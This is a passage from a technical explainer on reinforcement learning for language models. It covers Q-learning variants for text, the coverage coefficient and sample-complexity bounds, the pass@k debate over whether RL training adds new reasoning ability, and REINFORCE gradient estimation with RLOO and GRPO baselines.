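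Other changes suggested the same cause. Results improved a lot when the researchers considered only the tokens that the frozen model found most likely. The number of tokens allowed made little difference up to about 2,000, but results got worse beyond that. They also tried a dueling network, which predicts a value for the state and adds an advantage for each token. The advantages start at zero, so the estimate for a rare token stays close to the state's value instead of being arbitrary. This worked significantly better than the original design, and training the two parts separately gave the best Q-estimator.

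Even that version did worse than a network that predicts a single value for a whole unfinished text. In this setting, applying such a network to the text with a candidate token appended gives that token's Q-value. With this network, enumerating all the tokens does take a lot of computation, because each one needs its own evaluation. To reduce this, Han and colleagues evaluated only the most likely candidates, for example 20 at each step, and gave all other tokens the average of those values.

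### Keeping what pretraining taught

A base model's logits contain a lot of information about which token should come next. Q-learning methods for text often ignore these logits and add a new output layer, called a value head, with fresh weights. The value head can use the network's internal representation of the text, but it has to learn from scratch which tokens are good. According to *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), which studies code models trained on fixed datasets, earlier work found that generating text from such a value head was unstable. The paper uses policy gradients instead, partly because Q-learning defines its policy only indirectly, which makes the source of the instability hard to find.

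*Q-SFT* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2024) keeps the original output layer. It builds on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give high probability to the tokens in a dataset. Q-SFT weights each token by its estimated Q-value and spreads the remaining weight evenly over all other tokens. Training therefore raises a token's probability almost as usual if the token leads to success, but puts most of the weight on other tokens if it leads to failure.

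The resulting probability $p(a \mid s)$ doubles as a cautious estimate of the optimal Q-value $Q^*$. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the data, then

$$Q^*(s,a) \ge p(a \mid s) \ge \pi_\beta(a \mid s)\, Q^*(s,a)$$

for every token whose Q-value is not negligible. The theorem rules out falsely high values for these tokens, but for rare ones it leaves a wide range. If a token has a Q-value of 0.9 and makes up 0.1% of the data in that state, its estimate can be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.9. The theorem also assumes exact targets, whereas training has to estimate them.

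Hong and colleagues compared Q-SFT with plain supervised fine-tuning and with ILQL, a form of implicit Q-learning that uses new value heads. For the language games they used GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, and for the household tasks a version of LLaVA, a model that also takes images. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Starting weights | Supervised | ILQL | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
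| Chess | random | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Wordle | random | −3.81 | −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Twenty Questions | pretrained | −17.3 | −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Picking up an object | pretrained | 38% | 28% | 39% |
| Cooling an object | pretrained | 0% | 2% | 18% |

In chess and Wordle, the networks started from random weights, so there was no pretraining to preserve. Q-SFT and ILQL performed almost equally in Wordle, but Q-SFT did better in chess, so some of its advantage probably comes from the different loss. In another test, with only a tenth of the Twenty Questions data and larger versions of GPT-2, Q-SFT clearly outperformed ILQL, which supports the idea that Q-SFT makes better use of pretraining.

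### Reading logits as Q-values

There is also a mathematical reason to use the original output layer. Training often includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one training started from. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $Q^*$ includes its future cost, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

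This is a softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. The value $V^*$ is a smooth version of the maximum and approaches it as $\beta$ shrinks. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the logits of any language model are optimal Q-values for some reward function. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that each reward function corresponds to exactly one set of such Q-values.

A base model's logits are optimal for a reward function that makes the base model's own behaviour optimal. That may not be the reward function we want, because answers can be optimal under it and still be wrong. Training still has to find the logits that match the intended reward.

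The logits also don't determine the value of a state, because adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. In the arithmetic example, where the model writes "4" with probability 0.8 and "3" with probability 0.2, the logits could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. With $\beta$ = 1, the second pair implies a value 100 higher for the same behaviour.

Clavier and colleagues show that these arbitrary offsets disturb training. If every reward is zero, the reference model is already optimal and training should leave it unchanged. But a simple Q-learning loss on its logits is still positive because the offsets vary between positions, so training changes the model anyway. Their method, ShiQ, removes the problem by learning how far the logits should move from the reference model's. It also compares each position with all the rewards up to the end of the response, so a final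 reward affects every token in one update instead of moving back one token at a time.

The ShiQ experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On tasks that require a single answer, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG, a policy-gradient method that, unlike ShiQ, needs pairs of answers to compare. ShiQ did better than CoPG and another preference-based method on tasks in which the model calls software functions over several turns and can receive a reward after each turn. The experiments all used fixed datasets, so they don't show how ShiQ performs when a model learns from its own new responses.

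### Q-learning on planning problems

In theory, Q-learning can even have an advantage over policy gradients. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied planning as finding a path through a network of 100 points. A very small, single-layer language model received a start and a destination and wrote the points in between. The researchers treated the model's logits as Q-values and trained it with one-step targets.

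With an outcome reward for a valid path, Q-learning's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The analysis shows that this happens because, for a given destination, the logits of all other points end up equal, so they contain no information about which step to take.

With process rewards, the model received 1 for reaching the destination and lost 1 for each step between unconnected points. Q-learning then matched policy gradients on the training problems and did significantly better on new ones. For each pair of points, it could still produce several valid paths, whereas policy gradients without a penalty for drifting eventually produced only one. Q-learning worked about equally well off-policy, using paths from the starting model, which had been trained only to imitate sample paths.

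These advantages may not carry over to ordinary text. The theory assumes that the model's output depends only on the current point and the destination, so all routes to a point share one set of estimates, but in text different prefixes never lead to the same state. It also assumes that every combination of destination, current point and next point keeps appearing during training, but in text most tokens rarely appear. The process rewards were also exact, because the researchers knew the whole map.

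### Removing the chain

Outcome rewards alone can be enough if the method doesn't pass them back one token at a time. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, also treat logits as Q-values, but they add up the equations for all the tokens in a response. The values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

$$\ell_\theta(s_1,a_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \frac{R}{\beta} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

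Here $\ell_\theta(s_1,a_1)$ is the logit of the first token and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides. The reward $R$ enters directly, and the right-hand side contains no estimates from the network being trained, so errors in the network's estimates can't build up in the target.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 17,400 maths problems. They compared their method, TBRM, with two policy-gradient methods: PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. Averaging the reported accuracies over six maths benchmarks gives these percentages:

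| Model size | Before training | PPO, 1 response per prompt | TBRM, 1 response | GRPO, 4 responses | TBRM, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 23.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
| 7 billion | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

With the same number of responses, TBRM scored about one percentage point higher on average, though not on every benchmark. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, for instance, the larger model scored 25.4% with PPO and 24.1% with TBRM when each used one response per prompt. TBRM also needed a third less GPU memory and 22.5% less training time than PPO, because it has no critic.

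This is good evidence that a method based on Q-values can compete with policy gradients on language models. But it doesn't contradict Park's argument, because TBRM removes the chain of estimates that Park blames. The experiments also did little to test the reuse of old data, which is the main attraction of Q-learning. Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM can learn from text written by any policy, given enough coverage, but the model in their experiments wrote new responses at every training step. Those responses had at most 2,048 tokens, and a model with 7 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

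## What does starting from a pretrained language model change?

TBRM can learn from text written by another policy only if that policy gives good responses enough probability. At the start of training, the policy is usually the base model, and the probability it gives to good responses is its coverage. Coverage matters for every method that learns from a model's own attempts, because the model can learn from the reward for a good response only if it produces one.

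A pretrained network has two advantages over a table. It shares parameters across prompts, and it starts with most of the probability on sensible text, so some early attempts earn a reward. Neither advantage is enough alone. A network with random weights also shares parameters, but it writes gibberish, which almost never earns a reward. If a program instead copied a base model's probabilities into a table and corrected each row separately, it would find some correct answers to the training prompts, but they wouldn't help it with a new prompt.

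### What carries over from one text to another

In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the models could also handle problems with more numbers than they had trained on, and tree shapes new to them. They learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on trees with most of the calculations in the right-hand branch.

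*Composition-RL* (2026) chains two maths problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs also did better on chains of three than models trained on the original single problems. Accuracy was 69.4% instead of 40.3% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78.4% instead of 58.5% for one with 30 billion.

This transfer has limits. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but didn't reliably improve on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new kind of strategy.

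Because tasks share parameters, training on one can also make a model worse at others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better while the other got worse.

### How often a correct answer turns up

Suppose only one answer, 100 tokens long, earns the reward. A model that picks tokens at random would almost never produce it. If a base model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it writes the whole answer with probability 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about once in 38,000 samples. If the probability is 0.99 per token, it writes the answer about once in 3 samples.

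The average here is the geometric mean, the hundredth root of the product of the 100 probabilities. It reflects how much a single unlikely token lowers the probability of the whole answer. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.001, the answer appears only once in about 2,700 samples, although the ordinary average is still 0.98.

Real tasks are usually easier, because many different strings count as correct. A maths checker often checks only the final result, so any wording and any valid method can pass. The chance of a correct response is the sum of the probabilities of all acceptable responses. If there are 1,000 acceptable responses, each 100 tokens long with an average token probability of 0.9, about one sample in 38 is correct.

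These frequencies determine whether training can start. GRPO, for example, judges each response by comparing its score with the average for the same prompt. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every response scores 0, the average is also 0, so every estimated advantage is 0 and the rewards from that prompt contribute nothing to the model's update. With 16 responses, the chance of at least one success is 0.04% if correct answers appear once in 38,000 samples, but 99.9% if they appear about once in 3.

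### The coverage coefficient

Foster and colleagues measure coverage with a single number. As before, let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the base model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and let $\pi^*_\beta$ be the best policy under that penalty. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response $y$ to any prompt $x$. It is roughly the number of responses we have to draw from the base model before we get a good one, so a small coefficient means good coverage. If the best policy always writes the one required answer, the coefficient is about 38,000 in the first example and 2.7 in the second. With 1,000 acceptable answers it is about 38, because the best policy can keep the base model's mixture of correct answers and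 drop the wrong ones.

The coefficient is a maximum, so one prompt that the base model handles very badly can make it enormous, even if the model does well on the rest.

The penalty also limits the coefficient. If $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in reward, the best policy can't raise any probability by more than a factor of $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$. With $R_{\max}$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. With this penalty, the best policy would write the 1-in-38,000 answer only 37% of the time, because writing it more often would increase the penalty by more than it increased the reward.

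### Few rewards, many samples

Learning which responses are good and actually producing one are separate problems. Foster and colleagues separate them by counting two kinds of request. A reward query asks for the score of a response, while a sampling query asks a model to write one. In the weaker version of their framework, the learner can sample only from the base model. In the stronger version, it can sample from any model in a family of the form

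$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\langle \theta, \phi(x,y) \rangle}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe the response, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The theory assumes that the best policy belongs to this family. The learner gets the features of a response only after sampling it.

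Under these assumptions, the number of reward queries can depend on $d$ instead of on the number of possible texts, as in the earlier bound of about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. The difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, with the same $d$ weights for every pair. Each pair of scores therefore helps to determine weights that predict the scores of all other responses, including those not yet sampled.

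But knowing what features a good response has doesn't produce the response. Foster and colleagues prove that, constants aside, the number of sampling queries in the worst case is at least

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\ \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\max}}{\beta}\right)\right\}$$

unless the learner asks for almost as many rewards as there are possible responses. This holds even in the stronger version of the framework. Every sample takes time to write, so the bound applies to running time as well.

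The proof constructs a problem with one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. A model from the family is unlikely to write this response unless its weights $\theta$ are almost exactly right. The learner can either search for those weights, which takes a number of attempts exponential in $d$, or find the hidden response by drawing about $C_{\text{cov}}$ responses from the base model.

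*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) calls this a "discovery" bottleneck. Unless the base model already writes a good response within a reasonable number of attempts, the search needs exponentially many. The exponential term in the bound doesn't reduce that number, since it is never smaller than $C_{\text{cov}}$.

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that takes advantage of good coverage. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and gets scores only for pairs whose difference in features is unlike those already scored, so it can search widely without needing more scores. It then fits the weights to these scores, uses the weights to predict rewards for new samples from the base model, and keeps samples with high predicted rewards more often. The number of samples grows with the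 coverage coefficient, but the number of reward queries doesn't depend on it.

The resulting policy is slow to use, however, because it needs on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ samples from the base model for each answer, whereas ordinary training produces a model that answers in one attempt. Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores only with ordinary members of the family can't always achieve a reasonable running time with few reward queries, even when coverage is good.

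### What happens beyond the base model's reach

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study how much an actual policy-gradient method can gain from a base model. Their model also has fixed features and adjustable weights, but it applies them to one token at a time. As before, each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$ tokens.

The main assumption is a margin. There must be a weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 that, after any correct prefix, gives the correct next token a score at least $\gamma$ higher than every other token:

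$$\langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i}) \rangle \ \ge\ \langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{1:i-1}, y) \rangle + \gamma$$

Here $y^*_{1:i}$ is the correct response up to token $i$, and $y$ is any wrong token at position $i$. The feature vectors have length at most 1. With a large margin, a slightly inaccurate weight vector still picks the right tokens, so the model needs fewer examples.

Suppose the base model writes the correct response to a test prompt with probability $\alpha$. A variant of policy gradient can then raise this probability to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of reward queries of order

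$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The term $1/\alpha$ is the number of attempts it takes, on average, to find a correct response. With $\gamma$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the formula gives 12,000 queries if the base model succeeds once in 100 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million, the formula gives 100 million.

The number of queries needed for high accuracy over all prompts depends on how likely the base model is to succeed on the hardest ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure this with a likelihood quantile, which is the value that the base model's success probability stays at or below on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. If the base model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success on the worst 5% of prompts, training may need millions of queries to bring the total error below 5%. If its chance on those prompts is no better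 than that of random tokens, the number of queries can again be of order $k^N$.

More careful pretraining doesn't remove this barrier in the worst case. With too few labelled examples, every pretraining algorithm of this type can leave a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts with essentially random success probabilities. With clearly more examples, pretraining alone reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$, so reinforcement learning can improve on it only slightly.

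A process reward can keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially with response length. If a checker reports after every token whether the text so far is correct, the learner can find the first token, keep it, and move on to the second. For a response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$, this takes about $Nk$ attempts in the worst case instead of $k^N$. When both are ten, that is 100 attempts instead of 10 billion. The required number of reward queries falls to the order of $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. It can be lower still if the base model gives every correct token a reasonable probability, even if it almost never gets the whole response right.

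The checker has to be perfect, though, and have access to the only correct response. With ordinary text, it would instead have to determine whether an unfinished argument can still succeed, which is the value that is so hard to estimate during training.

In an artificial task with 128 tokens per response, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tracked four prompts on which the base model's success probability was below 10<sup>−12</sup>. Training with outcome rewards did not noticeably raise any of these probabilities, but training with process rewards raised their average.

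### How far the theorems apply to real models

In both theories, the features are fixed and training changes only the weights applied to them, as in a language model with every layer frozen except the last. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that training after pretraining is often similarly "lazy", meaning the network's internal representations hardly change. If the representations do change, training can create features that make a previously hidden connection between problems easy to use, and the theorems don't cover that case.

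The theorems also describe worst cases. The proof by Foster and colleagues uses a single prompt, so the learner has no easier prompts to learn from. In actual training, success on easier problems can raise the chance of success on harder ones, as in the Countdown experiments. The model may therefore learn to solve a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts without anyone sampling a million solutions. But the training problems may not build on each other in this way, and when they don't, the bounds are realistic.

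Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared their theory with how two models, Qwen3-8B-Base and its post-trained version, performed on 500 maths problems. Each model made 64 attempts at each problem, and on some problems it failed every time. This fits the idea of a barrier, but 64 attempts are too few to tell an impossible problem from one the model solves once in 1,000 attempts.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

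Researchers usually test what a model can reach with pass@k, the fraction of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in a single attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In practice, evaluators draw $n \ge k$ responses, count the $c$ that are correct, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. This gives an unbiased estimate of the formula above.

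Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

### Does training only bring out what was already there?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models and started a continuing dispute. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested models trained on code and on problems with images. Most of these models had already been trained on instructions or on another model's solutions. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models caught up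 and usually overtook them as $k$ grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k$ = 128.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The choice of algorithm made little difference, since the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256 was around 43 points for all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tested. They concluded that training makes a model more often find solutions the base model could already find, and doesn't give it new ones.

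They also measured how predictable the trained model's responses were to the base model, using perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the responses the base model itself was most likely to write. This supports their conclusion, but they checked only two competition problems, with 16 responses from each model.

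By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's written solutions, a method called distillation, outperformed its base model at every $k$ tested. The solutions contained text that the base model would rarely or never have written itself.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison, especially on AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use and whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that tries many different numbers can get answers right without solving the problems.

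Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems that each model had answered correctly. On AIME, they found a valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and to four of six for the trained model. These samples are small. The starting models also caught up on code, where the evidence is stronger because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

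*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different conclusion about mathematics. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so the stricter measure lowered its scores, while the trained model's scores stayed high. But another language model, with 8 billion parameters, judged the reasoning, and its mistakes affect the result.

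Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence for a new ability in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned an old computer game about sorting robots into a new, small programming language and wrote new puzzles for it. On one type of puzzle, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of 0% across 100 test problems. That means at least 12,800 failed attempts, so its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000.

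Sun and colleagues made no progress when they rewarded a model only for fully correct programs. They then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model improved somewhat, but progress soon stalled with almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

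This result contradicts the claim that reinforcement learning can never teach a model to solve problems it couldn't already solve in a realistic number of attempts. It is compatible with the theorems because partial credit gave the model information that an outcome reward of 0 or 1 doesn't contain. Not every task offers partial credit.

Another way past the barrier is to show the model a few solutions. Cai and colleagues worked with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the starting models. They then ran three rounds of a different procedure, which looks for problems that a model solves rarely or never in 256 attempts. A teacher supplies solutions to about 20 of these problems, the model learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning follows. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than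 in the starting models. This shows how few examples may be enough to get reinforcement learning started, but not that it could have found the missing steps without the teacher.

### Coverage can grow or shrink

The October 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues helps explain why earlier results disagreed. They measured coverage with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1,024, from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma also gained coverage on BoxNet, although its pass@1 fell.

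Small changes in the set-up could affect whether training raised or lowered a model's coverage. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training data reversed the direction of the change in its coverage on CodeContests, a programming benchmark. The same mathematics training moved Qwen's and Gemma's coverage on the 2025 AIME problems in opposite directions.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods Qwen used before and after training. They took 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions, and a language model grouped the responses by their main idea. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained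 model's responses used a faster binary search.

A base model may be able to use a method even if the method doesn't appear in 16 sampled responses. If the model uses the method in 5% of its responses, there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 will include it.

Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model to explain both directions. The model first chooses a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely on all similar problems. It can therefore suppress a strategy needed for another problem, or make a rare but useful one common.

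Their theorem gives conditions for each case. The figures here are for 1,024 attempts and assume that the model always carries out a valid strategy correctly. If training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and the base model's success rate is above about 0.3% on at least 95% of all problems, the base model's pass@1,024 is more than 10 percentage points higher than the trained model's. If instead the base model's success rate is at most about 0.02% on at least 20% of problems, and the trained model's is above 0.3% on at least 95%, the trained model's pass@1,024 is more than 5 points higher.

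So coverage at a fixed number of attempts can grow even if the model learns no new strategy. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, pass@1,024 rises from about 10% to 87%, while pass@1 rises by only 0.19 percentage points. The analysis assumes fixed features and unrelated training problems, so it shows that this explanation is possible, but it may not account for every measured change.

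A trained model's own pass@k can also understate what it has learned. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the text, but whenever the two models preferred different next tokens, the program took the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. In a larger run with the same 4-billion-parameter models, the percentages were:

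| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Combination | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

At 256 attempts, the base and trained models did equally well, but the combination solved more problems than either. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model could still be due to chance. The combination probably benefits from the trained model's better decisions while keeping more of the base model's variety. It runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation than either model alone for the same number of attempts.

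When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, it gained 35% of the trained model's improvement in pass@1. The trained model also tends to write "Wait", but forcing the base model to do so at fixed points made its performance much worse. Word choices later in a response seem to help only when they fit the text around them.

All these comparisons depend on which solutions count as within the model's reach. A language model gives every token some probability, so in principle it can write any text, and with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct proof. But standard evaluations add a cut-off. Yue, Cheng and Zhang and their colleagues mostly used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token will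 never appear, however large $k$ is. Training that makes this token likely enough to be kept makes the solution possible in the evaluation, even though the base model might occasionally have written it without the cut-off.

### Worst cases and solved conjectures

The theorems may seem to conflict with AI systems' achievements in mathematics in 2026. In October, for example, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

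A model is more likely to produce a long proof than the probability of any single string suggests, because a proof can take many forms, and a system can try several approaches, check intermediate results and correct its mistakes. If the model had to write one particular text of 10,000 tokens in a single attempt, it would succeed about once in 10<sup>44</sup> samples with an average token probability of 0.99, and about once in 22,000 with 0.999.

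The bounds allow such results because they only rule out a method that is guaranteed to find good responses efficiently for every problem, regardless of the base model's coverage. They don't determine how much probability a particular model assigns to the steps of a particular proof. The published proof doesn't reveal this either, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and a long search with many attempts could each have contributed, and the text doesn't show how much each did.

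## How is the policy gradient estimated, and how noisy is the estimate?

A base model with good coverage writes some responses that earn a reward. Training then adjusts the model's billions of parameters to make such responses more likely. Most methods start from REINFORCE, a formula Ronald Williams published in 1992 that estimates the direction in which to adjust the parameters. The estimates are right on average, but a single one can be far off.

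### The REINFORCE estimator

For one prompt $x$, the expected reward is the sum over all responses of their probability times their reward. The parameters $\theta$ affect only the probabilities, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every parameter. The step uses the rule $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$. The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself writes, so sampling can estimate it. With $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_N$, the estimate is

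$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y_i$ more likely. Software computes it the same way as in pretraining. If rewards are 0 or 1, REINFORCE amounts to ordinary training on the model's own correct responses.

The formula doesn't need a table, because the network can compute this direction for any text it has just written. It doesn't need a maximum over actions either, because it uses only the rewards of the sampled responses. It also doesn't need a model of the environment. When an agent uses a search engine, the probability of the episode includes the probability of each search result, but those probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient.

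### One score for every token

With an outcome reward, the same number multiplies the direction for every token in the response, so every token receives the same credit. Jang shows in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026) that this holds even if each token counts as a separate action.

In the arithmetic example "17 + 25 =", the model writes 42 with probability 0.72. Suppose we subtract 0.72 from every reward. A response of 42 then gives each of its tokens a credit of +0.28, while a response of 43 gives each token −0.72, including the correct "4". After a first "4", the model gets the answer right 90% of the time, so the average credit for "4" is 0.9 × 0.28 − 0.1 × 0.72 = +0.18, which equals its advantage. The credit is therefore right on average, but any single episode gives "4" either +0.28 or −0.72.

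### Baselines

The 0.72 in this example is a baseline. Subtracting a baseline $b$ leaves the estimate unbiased because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The proof takes the baseline $b$ out of the sum, so $b$ must not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. It may depend on the prompt and, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) explains, on the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

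Suppose two responses earn rewards of 100 and 101. Without a baseline, the update pushes strongly towards both, which easily obscures the small difference between them. Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 gives them credits of −0.5 and +0.5.

The usual choice is the value of the prompt. According to Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, this choice minimises the variance under suitable conditions. PPO estimates the value with a critic, while other methods use the rewards of a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response with the average of the others:

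$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$. This breaks the independence rule, because $\bar R$ includes the response's own reward. The damage is harmless, however. Han and Hu show that

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

so the group mean makes every gradient estimate smaller by the same factor, about 6% for groups of 16. A slightly higher learning rate (the size of each update) compensates for it. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards:

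$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}$$

### A group of four

Suppose the model answers "17 + 25 =" four times and writes 42, 43, 42 and 42. The group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$ = 0.433. The credits are:

| Response | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 43 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.75 | −1.73 |
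| 42 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.58 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.25 | +0.58 |

All four responses start with "4", and in each method the four credits add up to zero, so the contributions from this token cancel. The update acts on the second token, where it favours "2" over "3". Comparing responses within a group can therefore be enough to locate the mistake if the responses are identical up to that point. Long responses usually diverge after a few tokens, and from then on correct and incorrect steps in the same response receive the same credit.

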